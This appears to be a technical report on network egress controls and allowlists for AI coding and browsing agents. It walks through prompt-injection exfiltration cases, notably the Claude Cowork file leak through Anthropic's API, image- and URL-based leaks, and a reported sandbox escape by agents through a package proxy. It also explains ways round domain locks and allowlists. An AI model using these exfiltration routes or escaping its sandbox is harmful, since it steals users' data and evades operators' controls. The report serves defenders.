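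The organisation's list adds to a repository's list rather than replacing it. If an administrator only enters three approved domains, all three become available in every repository, but repositories can still add more, and the recommended list stays on. To limit access to those domains and GitHub's own hosts, the administrator also has to turn off the recommended list, forbid repository rules and require the firewall. GitHub's documentation describes no deny rules, so an organisation that objects to one host on the recommended list apparently has to turn off the whole list and rebuild it without that host.

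By August 2026, GitHub had added firewall settings for Copilot code review, which comments on proposed changes. These settings are separate from the cloud agent's, so restricting one feature doesn't restrict the other. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall and advises against treating it as a comprehensive defence.

### Claude Code's managed-domain lock

Administrators can send settings to every developer's copy of Claude Code. If a managed setting is a simple switch, such as whether the sandbox is on, the administrator's value overrides the developer's. But Claude Code normally merges the administrator's list of allowed domains with the developer's, so a developer can allow hosts that the administrator didn't list.

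When `allowManagedDomainsOnly` is on, Claude Code allows only the domains permitted in the administrator's settings and blocks all other hosts without prompting the user. Only an administrator can then replace the built-in proxy.

The lock doesn't turn on the sandbox, so an administrator has to do that separately. Even then, a developer can bypass the lock by adding commands to the list of those that run outside the sandbox. As of October 2026, an administrator could stop a repository from adding commands to that list, but developers could still add them in their personal settings. The lock therefore protects against hostile repositories and routine approvals, but not against a developer who deliberately bypasses it or exempts a tool just to make it work. A company that needs a firm limit also has to enforce it outside the developer's machine.

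### Administrator controls for Codex and GitLab Duo

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a similar lock for Codex on developers' machines. An administrator can list allowed and denied domains and make the allowed list exclusive. If the administrator makes it exclusive but lists no domains, the domains that users have added stop working. These rules filter traffic only when commands already have network access, and don't grant that access. They also offer little protection if a developer can choose a mode with no sandbox, so the administrator has to restrict the modes too. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, administrators can also limit which permission profiles are available, and Codex then refuses all others, including any that OpenAI adds later.

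As of June 2026, OpenAI's sample network policy permitted two domain patterns, but it also opened every Unix socket and gave commands wider access to local and private networks. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes the socket setting as dangerous and suitable only for tightly controlled environments. An administrator who copied the sample to restrict an agent's internet access would have weakened the agent's isolation from other programs on the machine.

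Companies can publish the Codex policy from OpenAI's website, and Codex downloads it when a user signs in. If the download fails and the machine has no valid saved copy, Codex continues without the policy. The same rules in a system file on each machine should still apply, because Codex uses local files to fill in whatever the downloaded policy doesn't set.

Group policies can fail less visibly. If a user belongs to several groups, Codex applies only the first matching policy and doesn't take missing settings from the others. For example, if the contractor policy restricts only file access and a later policy for all engineers contains the domain list, a contractor who is also an engineer gets the file restrictions but not the domain list.

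Codex can also send approval requests to a second model instead of the user, and an administrator can require this. The reviewing model checks, among other things, whether an action would expose data or look for credentials. The administrator can specify which destinations the company trusts. OpenAI uses this kind of review for its own developers. The review applies only to actions that already need approval, so it doesn't examine an upload to a domain that the network policy allows.

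GitLab gives administrators two modes. In flexible mode, projects can add domains and can turn the recommended list on or off, whatever the administrator chose. In strict mode, a project can only tighten the policy, for example by denying a domain or turning off the recommended list. GitLab ignores any domains the project tries to allow. The host names GitLab needs for its own service remain open in both modes.

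### What official and industry guidance asks for

NVIDIA's red team treats egress control as mandatory, partly to prevent data theft. An agent with an open network can also connect to an attacker's machine and take commands from it, which would let the attacker explore the developer's computer directly. The red team recommends a narrow allowlist, with a prompt for every other host.

Once a developer turns it on, Claude Code's local sandbox comes fairly close to what the red team recommends, although its approvals last longer. The cloud presets are much broader. Their lists of 71 or 170 entries, chosen to suit almost any software project, are hard to describe as "tightly scoped", the red team's phrase for an acceptable allowlist. They are still far narrower than an open network, and a team can replace them with the few hosts its project uses.

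Government guidance is less specific. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the United States' civilian cybersecurity agency, announced joint advice with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The full text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), names network egress directly in only one recommendation. That recommendation is for human review or approval of actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets, network egress and the deletion of critical records.

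Taken literally, this would require a person to approve every outbound connection. Few teams could work that way, because a single installation may contact several hosts and make hundreds of requests. The agencies also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. One reasonable reading is that a person may approve a short list of destinations in advance and review requests to any others. Approval by a second model wouldn't satisfy the request for human approval, though the agencies separately recommend using a second agent to check new tasks against policy.

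The guidance warns that incomplete or outdated allow lists of resources, system calls and commands can give agents more access than intended. It doesn't call for domain allowlists, but the same concern applies to an old domain list, since a domain can change owners after its original service closes.

The agencies make other recommendations that affect network design without mentioning domains. They advise operators to isolate agents from one another, apply controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, and adapt data loss prevention to how agents behave. They also warn that a compromised agent could use its tools to send data out unnoticed, partly because tools may run outside the system's monitoring. Following this advice would require operators to restrict connectors as well as shell commands.

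The agencies' broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A coding agent with access to a private repository and working credentials would often fall outside that limit, whatever its network settings. The guidance therefore gives little help to a company that has already decided to use such an agent and needs to know which hosts to permit. NVIDIA's advice is more useful for that decision, although the company sells agent software and is drawing on its own team's experience.

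## How data leaves through allowed domains

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can read a folder the user has chosen. An egress proxy limits the machine's connections to a list of approved hosts. In early 2026 that list included `api.anthropic.com`, because Cowork has to call Anthropic's service to work, and this entry let an attacker take the user's files.

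### The Claude Cowork leak

*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published by the security company PromptArmor two days after Cowork's release as a research preview, demonstrates an attack that steals a user's files. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account through Anthropic's Files API. Cowork never asked the user to approve anything. Willison (2026), in a 14 January blog entry about the demonstration, also titled *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, points out that Anthropic had restricted Cowork's domains to help prevent this kind of theft.

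PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5, which resists planted instructions better, sent out customer records through the same function.

The proxy found `api.anthropic.com` on its list and let the upload through. The hostname was genuine, and storing files is a normal use of the API. The only thing wrong was the key, which determined whose account received the files, and the hostname does not identify the account. A traffic log would probably have shown only a successful call to an approved service.

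Anthropic identifies its custom-built proxy as the part that failed and concludes that developers should be wary of components they build themselves. The leak is weak evidence for that advice, because the mistake was in the proxy's rule, which the proxy enforced correctly. A mature commercial proxy with the same rule would have allowed the same upload.

Anthropic had also been warned. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the same weakness in the code-running feature of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. According to *Claude Pirate*, on his blog Embrace The Red, he reported it on 25 October 2025, and the reviewers closed the report an hour later as a model safety issue outside the programme's scope. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such leaks were in scope and that it had closed the report in error. PromptArmor reported that the weakness was still open when Cowork launched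 in January.

The claude.ai setting that Rehberger tested was called "Package managers only", but the first host on its list was `api.anthropic.com`. A user who relied on the name had no reason to expect the list to include a host that accepts uploads. Rehberger's first attempt worked, but Claude then refused his planted instructions for some time, until he found a version that worked again. Claude's refusals gave some protection, but not enough to make up for allowing that host.

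At the time, Anthropic advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. That is a lot to expect of Cowork's intended users, office workers who may not be able to read the commands it runs. The upload was also a single request, so even an attentive user might have noticed too late.

### Why Anthropic put the repair inside the virtual machine

Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that decrypts traffic to its API. Each Cowork session has its own token, with narrower rights than the user's login, and the proxy passes only requests that carry that token. It rejects a request with an attacker's key, even though the key is valid and the hostname is on the list. A hijacked agent can presumably still upload files with the session's token, but they should end up in the user's own account. Rehberger had proposed much the same principle in October, that the sandbox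 should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic couldn't easily have made this check on its servers. A server receives a valid key and a file, and the key's owner is entitled to store files. Anthropic says its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program. Inside the virtual machine, however, every request comes from one user's session, so another customer's key has no legitimate use there.

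The new proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address. Otherwise, an agent with a valid token might use the API to contact hosts that aren't on the allowlist.

An egress proxy should be out of the agent's control, but the new one runs inside the virtual machine, so code that gained full control of that machine might be able to disable it. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms Anthropic describes in Cowork's original design would survive such a takeover because they run outside the guest system, but the new proxy probably wouldn't. It's a good defence against planted instructions that misuse ordinary tools, and a weaker one against code that can also break the guest system's protections.

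### An allowlist entry grants functions

Before the leak, Anthropic thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant" that permits every function available at that domain. Anthropic had allowed its API so that Cowork could call the model, but this also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

The idea is easy to write down. Let *F*(*h*) be the set of things a program can do at host *h*. If the allowlist contains the hosts *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, the agent's reach is the union

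*R* = *F*(*h*₁) ∪ *F*(*h*₂) ∪ … ∪ *F*(*h*ₙ).

Private data is safe from this kind of theft only if *R* contains no function that can deliver it to an outsider, so a single allowlist entry that provides such a function puts the data at risk. Removing that entry helps only if no remaining entry provides the same function. For example, an operator might remove `gist.github.com`, where GitHub users publish snippets of text, but leave `api.github.com`, through which a program can create the same snippets.

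Long lists are hard to keep safe for the same reason. If each host independently had a 5% chance of offering such a function, the chance that no host on a list of 12 offered one would be 54% (0.95¹²). That chance would fall to 2.6% for the 71 entries in OpenAI's preset and to less than 0.02% for the 170 or so in GitLab's. The 5% is only an illustration, and real hosts aren't independent, since several often belong to one company. But an operator who checks 12 hosts thoroughly is in a much better position than one who accepts a long preset because each name on it looks respectable.

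An operator can also shrink *F*(*h*) without removing the host from the allowlist. Anthropic did this in Cowork by allowing requests to `api.anthropic.com` only if they carried the session's token. A rule that permits only downloads, or only one folder on a server, has a similar effect.

### Four properties that make an entry risky

Some hosts let anyone publish. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives the example of npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Operators allow npm so that agents can install packages, but anyone with a free account can also upload one, so a hijacked agent could publish private data as a package for the attacker to download. GitHub carries the same risk, and an attacker can also post new instructions in a public repository for a hijacked agent to keep fetching.

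Docker warned in its March 2026 documentation that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` could open a channel for exfiltration. A sample policy for "strict control" on the same page, meant to allow only package repositories, allowed `github.com`.

Other hosts accept uploads under any account, as Anthropic's API did, so an attacker can have the data sent to their own private account. Keeping the user's credentials out of the sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the attacker supplies the key. To stop it, the proxy has to check or replace that key.

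Cloud companies give customers names under a shared parent domain, so a wildcard such as `*.amazonaws.com` matches the storage of every Amazon customer, including storage an attacker creates after the rule is written. PromptArmor advises allowing the exact name of the resource the agent needs instead.

Finally, some services fetch other URLs on request. Translation sites, web archives and link previewers do this openly, and many company tools do it as a secondary function. The egress proxy allows the connection because the host is approved, and the host then contacts a URL that the agent chose. If that URL contains data, the request carries the data to a server outside the allowlist.

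Sorted this way, some entries from GitLab's recommended list of November 2026 look as follows:

| Entry | Why it is risky | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| `registry.npmjs.org` | Anyone can publish a package | Allow downloads only |
| `gist.github.com` | Anyone can publish text | Remove it, unless a build really uses it |
| `api.github.com` | Anyone can publish, and an attacker can supply the key | Allow only the project's repositories, with the operator's key |
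| `registry-1.docker.io` | Accepts container images under any account | Allow downloads of the images the project uses |
| `storage.googleapis.com` | Accepts uploads to any customer's storage | Allow downloads from one storage folder |
| `*.s3.amazonaws.com` | Any Amazon customer can create a matching host | Allow downloads from one exact hostname |
| `*.codeartifact.amazonaws.com` | Matches other customers' package registries | Allow the exact hostname of the company's registry |
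| `proxy.golang.org` | Fetches code from other servers on request | Use a company mirror with approved packages |

A rule that allows only one exact hostname can still be broad. Google's customers share `storage.googleapis.com`, and the path in the request can select whose storage the agent uses. The rule has to cover the path as well, so the proxy has to decrypt the connection to read it.

Git uses POST for both downloads and uploads, so a ban on POST would stop both. But git sends the two kinds of request to different paths on the server, so a proxy that can read paths can allow cloning and block pushes. OpenShell's policy entries can include rules on methods and paths, according to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to control which external APIs an AI agent can access* (2026).

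Data can leave through some hosts even when a rule allows only downloads. PromptArmor points out that a form on `docs.google.com` can receive an answer through a GET request. An attacker who owns the form can read the answer, and a proxy that checks only HTTP methods would treat the request as a download. If a site can accept data this way, the operator has to restrict which paths the agent can reach or leave the site off the allowlist.

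In OpenAI's preset for Codex cloud, as of May 2026, the `google.com` entry most likely covers Google's forms, which an attacker could use to collect data. The `azure.com` entry most likely covers the names that Microsoft's cloud customers choose for their virtual machines, so an attacker could rent a machine with a name the preset permits. GitLab's list avoids both problems by naming specific hosts.

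Many entries on both lists carry much less risk. Rust's download server, `static.rust-lang.org`, distributes files that one project publishes, and a stranger has no account there that could receive data. GitLab's list also includes hosts that few builds could need, such as `avatars.githubusercontent.com`, which serves profile pictures, and removing them would disrupt almost no builds.

An operator can't remove GitLab's own domain from the sandbox's allowlist, because the product depends on it. Cowork always allowed Anthropic's API for the same reason. For customers of GitLab's public service, that domain is `gitlab.com`, where strangers can also have accounts and public projects. GitLab's description of the sandbox mentions checks on domains but none on whose account a request uses, so a customer with sensitive code should ask whether accounts are checked. A company that runs GitLab on its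 own servers is less exposed, because it decides who gets an account.

PromptArmor would also exclude personal websites from the allowlist of any agent that handles sensitive data, unless the owner has a long-standing good reputation. Even a site with no upload function receives any data an agent puts in the URL it requests.

### A precedent from web browsers

Web developers had the same problem ten years earlier, with lists of hosts that were supposed to contain only safe content. In a cross-site scripting attack, an attacker inserts a script into someone else's web page, where it can act as the visitor. Content Security Policy (CSP) is a browser feature that limits the damage. A site sends the browser a policy with each page, which can list the hosts from which the browser may load scripts. If an attacker inserts a reference to a script on their own server, the browser refuses to load it.

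In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google tested how well this worked. They found 26,011 distinct policies in a search index of about 106 billion pages and automatically checked each one for settings and listed hosts that would still let an attacker run a script.

| Policies | Number | Attackers could bypass | Listed an unsafe host |
|---|---|---|---|
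| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 94.72% | 75.81% |
| Policies meant to stop malicious scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% | 79.17% |
| The strictest of these | 2,437 | 51.05% | 41.65% |

The headline figure of 94.72% is weak evidence about allowlists because most of those policies contained a setting that permits scripts written directly into the page, which defeats the purpose whatever hosts are on the list. The strictest policies are better evidence. They avoided that setting and didn't allow scripts from everywhere, but more than two in five still listed a host that undid the protection.

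Most of the unsafe hosts belonged to well-known companies. Of the 15 hosts that policies listed most often, 12 let an attacker bypass the policy completely, and two more did if the policy also allowed a common but risky JavaScript feature. The automated search found no problem with the remaining host.

These hosts were legitimate and worked normally. Many had a function that returned data as a script and let the requester choose part of that script, which was then a common way to share data between sites. Others hosted AngularJS, a popular programming library that can execute instructions it finds in a page. Neither caused trouble on the host's own site, so its owner had no reason to remove it. They became dangerous only when another site listed the host as a safe source of scripts. Similarly, Anthropic's Files API was harmless until Cowork's sandbox gave a hijacked agent access to it.

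Longer allowlists were much easier to bypass. Very short lists were still fairly safe, but the median policy listed 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length. Fixing the worst hosts would hardly have helped, because an attacker needs only one suitable function and many hosts offered the same one. The ten hosts most useful to an attacker were enough to bypass 68% of all policies, but if all ten had removed the functions that made this possible, the remaining hosts would still have allowed bypasses of 66%.

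In February 2015, Google introduced a policy for part of Google Maps, and made five major changes to it that year to keep up with the application. The allowlist grew to 15 long paths, and at least one of them still led to an unsafe function.

Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended that sites stop using host lists to control scripts. Instead, the site puts a random, single-use value in its policy and in each script reference it writes, and the browser runs only scripts with that value. An attacker who inserts a reference can't guess the value. The site therefore approves individual scripts rather than whole hosts. Cowork's repaired proxy also checks for a token that the attacker lacks. The web page's value has to stay secret from the attacker, but Cowork's token works even though a hijacked agent may well be able to use it. The token is tied to the user's account, so an upload that carries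 it doesn't reach the attacker.

The study's percentages describe the web of 2016, and some of the bypasses relied on Flash, which browsers no longer run. The figures also don't measure how many agent allowlists contain an unsafe entry today. CSP's host lists for scripts control what code comes in, while an egress allowlist mainly controls what data goes out, so a host can be safe for one purpose and unsafe for the other. An agent with a shell can also do more with an allowed host than an attacker who can only insert a reference into a page, because the agent chooses the method, headers and body of every request.

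An egress proxy that decrypts traffic can enforce path rules after a redirect, which CSP does not. CSP lets developers restrict a listed host to certain paths, but browsers stopped enforcing the path after a redirect for privacy reasons. An attacker could therefore use a redirect on one listed host to load a forbidden file from another. When a sandboxed program follows a redirect, it sends a new request through the proxy, which can check the new host and path. The weakness of path rules in CSP is therefore not a reason to avoid them in such a proxy.

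### An allowed service lends its own connections

An attacker or an agent can also exploit a flaw in an allowed service and take it over. Whoever controls the service can use its network connections, so *F*(*h*) in the union grows to include everything that *h* can contact.

A package proxy is the most common example in companies that run agents or builds. The sandbox has no route to the internet and can contact only this internal server, which downloads packages from public registries and passes them on. Although the allowlist has only one entry, a machine inside the company's network, the strength of the policy depends on the proxy's software and on what the proxy may contact.

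In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models under internal evaluation escaped their sandbox through an allowed package proxy and gained access to the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach*, an analysis GitLab published in August, Abeles argues that anyone who runs code behind an egress allowlist should plan for the same kind of failure. Operators usually consider what data could leave through each allowlist entry but forget to consider what the service at the other end could contact.

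His most important recommendation is to limit the package proxy's own outbound connections to the registries it serves, so that an intruder who takes over the proxy can reach only those registries. A firewall or another machine should enforce this limit, because the intruder could change the proxy's own settings. Some risk would remain, since public registries accept uploads. A rule that allows only downloads would also have to be enforced outside the proxy, by something that can decrypt its traffic.

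Blocking the package proxy's unused functions makes a takeover less likely. A build only downloads files, so the operator can block requests to the proxy's administration pages, its configuration functions and the function that renews access tokens before they reach the server. This helps even against undiscovered flaws in the blocked functions, but not against flaws in the download function, which has to stay open.

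If the package server also accepts uploads from sandboxes, agents can use it to exchange files with one another, even if the operator has blocked direct connections between them. Giving each sandbox read-only access to the server prevents this. If agents need to publish results, they can upload them to a separate server with its own rules.

Monitoring works unusually well on a package proxy because normal traffic is predictable, with short connections, small downloads and mostly successful requests. Abeles suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, a series of requests for nonexistent packages and any call to an administration function. Because an alert arrives after the suspicious request, it is most useful when someone can cut off the sandbox quickly. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) recommends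 watching the agent as well, for behavior such as repeated failures followed by attempted workarounds.

According to Abeles, putting the sandbox and the package proxy on a private network wouldn't by itself have prevented the July incident, because the sandbox already had no route to the internet. A private network can also make the allowed service more valuable to an intruder, since other internal machines may trust it. Abeles recommends treating any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it faced the public internet, which means installing security updates promptly and requiring proper authentication, even from callers inside the company.

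The same review should cover services on the machine that runs the sandbox. GitLab's sandbox always allows `host.docker.internal`, the name programs in a Docker container can use to reach the host machine. The agent may therefore be able to reach a database or administration tool listening there, even if nobody added it to an allowlist. Customers of hosted sandboxes can't inspect the provider's machines, but Abeles advises them to ask which destinations the default allowlist permits and what those destinations can contact.

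## Restricting agents that browse the open web

An operator can check every host on a coding agent's allowlist, because a build contacts much the same hosts each time. An allowlist is harder to write for an agent that uses a browser on a cloud desktop, a rented virtual machine whose screen, mouse and keyboard the model controls. A user might ask such an agent to find a new supplier, whose site the operator can't list in advance. Even for a known site, the operator usually has to allow several hosts for one page to work.

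### Counting the hosts behind one page

Suppose the agent has to find the price of a pump filter. It searches the web and clicks on a result from an online shop. The hosts in this example are fictional, but their jobs are common on commercial sites:

| Host | What the browser gets from it | Needed to learn the price? |
|---|---|---|
| `search.example` | The search results | Yes |
| `click.example` | A redirect that records the click | Yes |
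| `shop.example` | A redirect to the "www" address | Yes |
| `www.shop.example` | The page's basic text | Yes |
| `cdn.example` | The scripts that fill in the page | Yes |
| `api.shop.example` | The current price and stock | Yes |
| `images.example` | Product photos | No |
| `fonts.example` | Fonts | No |
| `consent.example` | The cookie banner | No |
| `video.example` | A demonstration video | No |
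| `stats.example` | Visitor tracking | No |
| `ads.example` | Advertisements | No |

When an agent looks up one price, its browser contacts 12 hosts, and the agent needs six of them. Installing a Python package requires two hosts. If each shop requires four hosts in addition to the search engine's two, comparing prices at ten shops requires 42.

If the operator allows only `www.shop.example`, the page opens without a price because the browser can't fetch the script that requests it. The agent might then report that the shop doesn't sell the filter. A proxy that checks only hostnames can't solve this by allowing whatever the page needs, because connection requests don't distinguish the sites the agent chose to visit from the hosts the browser contacted to complete a page.

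Redirects can cause an allowlist to block harmless links or allow malicious ones. An egress proxy checks every new host, so it blocks a harmless link that passes through an unlisted click counter. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that a simpler check, which looks only at the address the agent first requests, can approve a link to a trusted site that immediately forwards the browser to an attacker's site.

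### How an address or an image carries data out

Opening a page sends its full URL to the site, and the URL can contain information about the user. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives a harmless example. A user asks where to buy a car, and ChatGPT offers a link that ends in "London" because it knows the user lives there. Following the link reveals the user's location to the car site. An attacker can use a planted instruction to make an agent open a URL containing something more private, such as an email address or a document title, and then read it in the site's logs.

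Images make this worse because a browser or chat app normally requests them without a click. If the agent's answer includes an image, the user's device may fetch it when the answer appears. That request bypasses the sandbox's egress proxy, so the allowlist can't block it. Link previews in messaging apps can have the same effect. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can message through chat apps, was exposed to this by default on Telegram.

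According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger reported the image leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft fixed its Bing chatbot that May with a Content Security Policy that generally prevented images from loading. OpenAI added a first check on addresses in December, but Rehberger later found ways to bypass it and places where OpenAI hadn't applied it, including the iPhone and Mac apps.

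Approving a site restricts where the agent can send requests, but not what data they contain. If the operator approves `shop.example`, the agent can request any URL there, including one it has built from the user's private data. If the operator approves only one exact URL, the agent can't change it to include that data.

### Site lists for fixed workflows

Some browser tasks use the same sites every day. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, gives the example of an agent that extracts customer records from one system and updates Salesforce. He recommends strict domain allowlists for production agents, and in this case the list would cover only those two services. The agent then couldn't visit an attacker's site or send data to an outside server, whatever instructions it had read.

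He argues that code has to set the limit, because prompt injection can fool the model, people approve permission requests out of habit, and a second model that screens for attacks reads the same untrusted text as the first. This is a strong case for an allowlist when the workflow is fixed.

Such a list blocks third-party servers, but data can still go to other people's accounts on the permitted sites, as in the Cowork leak. Vardanyan also gives the example of a research agent limited to sites such as LinkedIn, where strangers write the profiles and can receive messages. To stop the agent from posting or messaging, he would block clicks on page elements labelled with words such as "send" or "post". But he notes that even well-known sites contain unlabelled buttons, which such a rule would miss.

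The evidence for Vardanyan's recommendation is limited. He founded FillApp, which makes a browser agent, and draws on a year of running it. The agent completed 45 of 53 challenges in WebGames, a test of web skills, but this result doesn't show whether an allowlist protects data.

A strict allowlist rules out tasks that require the agent to discover sites, such as looking for new suppliers, comparing prices across the web, tracing a news claim to its original source or investigating an unfamiliar company. Adding a search engine to the list would let the agent read the results but not open most of them. Vardanyan accepts this limitation because he thinks developers should build specialised agents instead of general ones. His rule makes sense for agents with access to private records or powerful accounts, but it is too broad to apply to all production agents, because a research agent with no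 access to private data can reasonably browse more widely.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers whose agents control a desktop, also suggested a domain allowlist in October 2026. The allowlist was meant "to reduce exposure to malicious content", so Anthropic was considering what the agent might read as well as what it might send. The guide also recommends a virtual machine with minimal privileges, no access to sensitive data such as logins, and human confirmation of consequential actions. Anthropic automatically scans screenshots for planted instructions, but says the other precautions remain important.

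None of this advice restricts the network by itself. The developer's own program carries out every click and keystroke, so the developer has to build the allowlist and choose which features to give up. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes a similar tool for web pages, with a `navigate` command that opens an address. Checking the allowlist only when the agent uses `navigate` would miss some requests, because the agent can also reach a new site by clicking a link, and pages redirect and load images without it. The check therefore belongs in the browser or the egress proxy. As of October 2026, the tool's commands for uploading files and running scripts in a page were off by default. Leaving them off removes two ways to send data, though the agent can still type text into a form.

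### Policies inside the browser

A company's administrator can usually restrict employees' browsers to a list of addresses. Such policies generally apply to pages and not to every image or script inside them. In the pump filter example, the administrator would need to list four hosts (the search engine, its click counter and the shop's two addresses) instead of 12.

However, the unlisted images and scripts can still carry data. For example, a page that displays text the agent has typed might load an image from an address the agent chose. The browser's policy also doesn't apply to other programs on the same desktop. A firewall around the whole machine covers them, but then the administrator has to list all the supporting hosts again. Perplexity appears to offer this kind of firewall for Computer, its cloud agent. According to an unofficial copy of Perplexity's *Configuring network firewall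 policy for Computer*, administrators can list permitted domains, and sandboxes have unrestricted outbound access when the firewall is off.

Google's Chrome browser builds an allowlist for each task its Gemini agent performs, so nobody has to write one in advance. In the design Google described in December 2025, the agent's planner proposes origins, and a separate gate decides which are relevant. An origin is the combination of protocol, hostname and port that browsers use to keep sites apart. Gemini may read content from origins approved as read-only, and it may also act on those approved as read-writable, for example by clicking or typing.

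Chrome separates what the browser loads from what the model can use. Dataconomy's *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (2025) describes a shopping page where Gemini can read the product listings but not the banner ads. The ads can still load, so the page works, but an instruction hidden in one shouldn't reach the model. Data from approved sites can go only to sites the model is allowed to write to. CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* reports that Chrome also checks addresses the model has generated.

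The protection depends on how accurately the gate identifies relevant sites. If it wrongly approves an attacker's site, the agent can read that site and perhaps write to it. If it is too strict, the agent may be unable to use a booking form or payment box that a page embeds from another company. The origin sets also can't separate a shop's own product description from a malicious customer review on the same origin. For such cases, Google uses a second model that receives only a description of each proposed action, not the web page. Google Cloud says this model vetoes actions that don't fit the user's goal.

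### Opening only addresses that are already public

The link check that OpenAI described in January 2026 tests whether the company's crawler has already recorded an address, rather than whether the site is trustworthy. The crawler explores public web pages and records their addresses, much as a search engine does. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has already recorded is unlikely to contain a secret from someone's chat.

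Before ChatGPT automatically opens a page or loads an image, the system checks whether that exact address is in the index. If it is, ChatGPT can continue. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. In the pump filter example, the shop's public product page would probably pass, but a newly invented address on the same site wouldn't.

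OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls this protection Safe Url and explains why training the model isn't enough. OpenAI says the model refuses most known attacks. But an email written like an ordinary work message, an attack outside researchers reported in 2025, succeeded in half of the tests. If an attack gets past the model, Safe Url can show the user exactly what the agent would send and ask for confirmation, or block the request. As of March 2026, it also covered page visits in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and both searches and page visits in deep research, ChatGPT's feature for long web investigations.

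The check doesn't turn off any features, but it interrupts some legitimate work. Some sites opt out of being catalogued by OpenAI, so ChatGPT requests confirmation for every link to them. New pages and personalised search results are also likely to fail the check, since the crawler won't have visited them. When an agent works overnight, there may be nobody available to give confirmation.

OpenAI promises only that the check prevents data from leaking unnoticed through the web address. The page can still contain false information or a planted instruction, and the user may approve a bad link. Rehberger adds on Embrace The Red that an agent's choice among public addresses can still leak small amounts of data. He suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that repeated visits don't reach the site. He still considers the check a significant improvement if every OpenAI product uses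 it. Neither OpenAI post gives figures for how many leaks the check stops or how often it interrupts users unnecessarily.

Anthropic has used a related rule for the web fetch tool it offers developers. As Willison (2025) explained that September, the tool can't open addresses that Claude makes up, which blocks the usual way of sending out stolen data in a URL. But it accepts addresses from the results of the developer's own tools, so an attacker who can influence those results may be able to get around the rule. Developers who know which sites they need can also give the tool a domain allowlist.

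### Cached pages and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

A stricter system gives the agent only cached pages, which are copies the provider saved earlier, and refuses the request if no copy exists. Because the system never contacts the live site, an attacker's server receives nothing, whichever address the agent requests. The copies may be out of date, which is a serious drawback when the agent needs prices or news.

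ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode works this way. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organisations, and on 4 June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts. It is an optional setting for people such as executives and security staff, and OpenAI says most users don't need it. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, listed these effects in November 2026:

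| Feature | What Lockdown Mode does |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Limits it to cached pages |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates a browser | Turns it off |
| Deep research | Turns it off |
| Images | Stops retrieval from the web and may stop display in answers; uploads and image generation still work |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Stops users from giving generated code network access |
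| File downloads | Stops ChatGPT from downloading files to analyse; users can still upload them |
| Apps in personal and small business accounts | Blocks live access and changes to outside services where they conflict with its protections |
| Apps in company-managed workspaces | Leaves the choice to administrators |
| Codex | Leaves network access unchanged |

Lockdown Mode turns the browser agent off, so it doesn't make the agent safe to use with private data. The user is left with a chatbot that can read stored pages. That may suit someone who only wants answers about confidential documents, but it doesn't suit someone who needs the agent to book travel or check today's prices.

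Instructions planted in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. In company workspaces, apps are the main remaining way for data to leave. OpenAI advises administrators not to let an app make changes unless they are sure that an attacker can't see the result. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, but it can supply private data that an attacker then steals through another route. Users of personal and self-serve business accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat. A company that uses Codex has to restrict its network separately.

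Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, praises Lockdown Mode because fixed rules enforce it instead of another model that an attacker could fool. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. That seems right, since Safe Url still permits live requests and sometimes relies on the user's judgement. OpenAI also labels some network features, such as internet access in Codex, "Elevated Risk", but the label only informs users.

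### Separating the web reader from private data

Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents one site from reading another's data. An agent can undermine it by reading a malicious page in one tab and the user's email in another. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports a theft of this kind from Atlas in agent mode. The paper also reports that the preconditions exist in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet if a prompt injection succeeds, but it doesn't demonstrate the full theft in those three.

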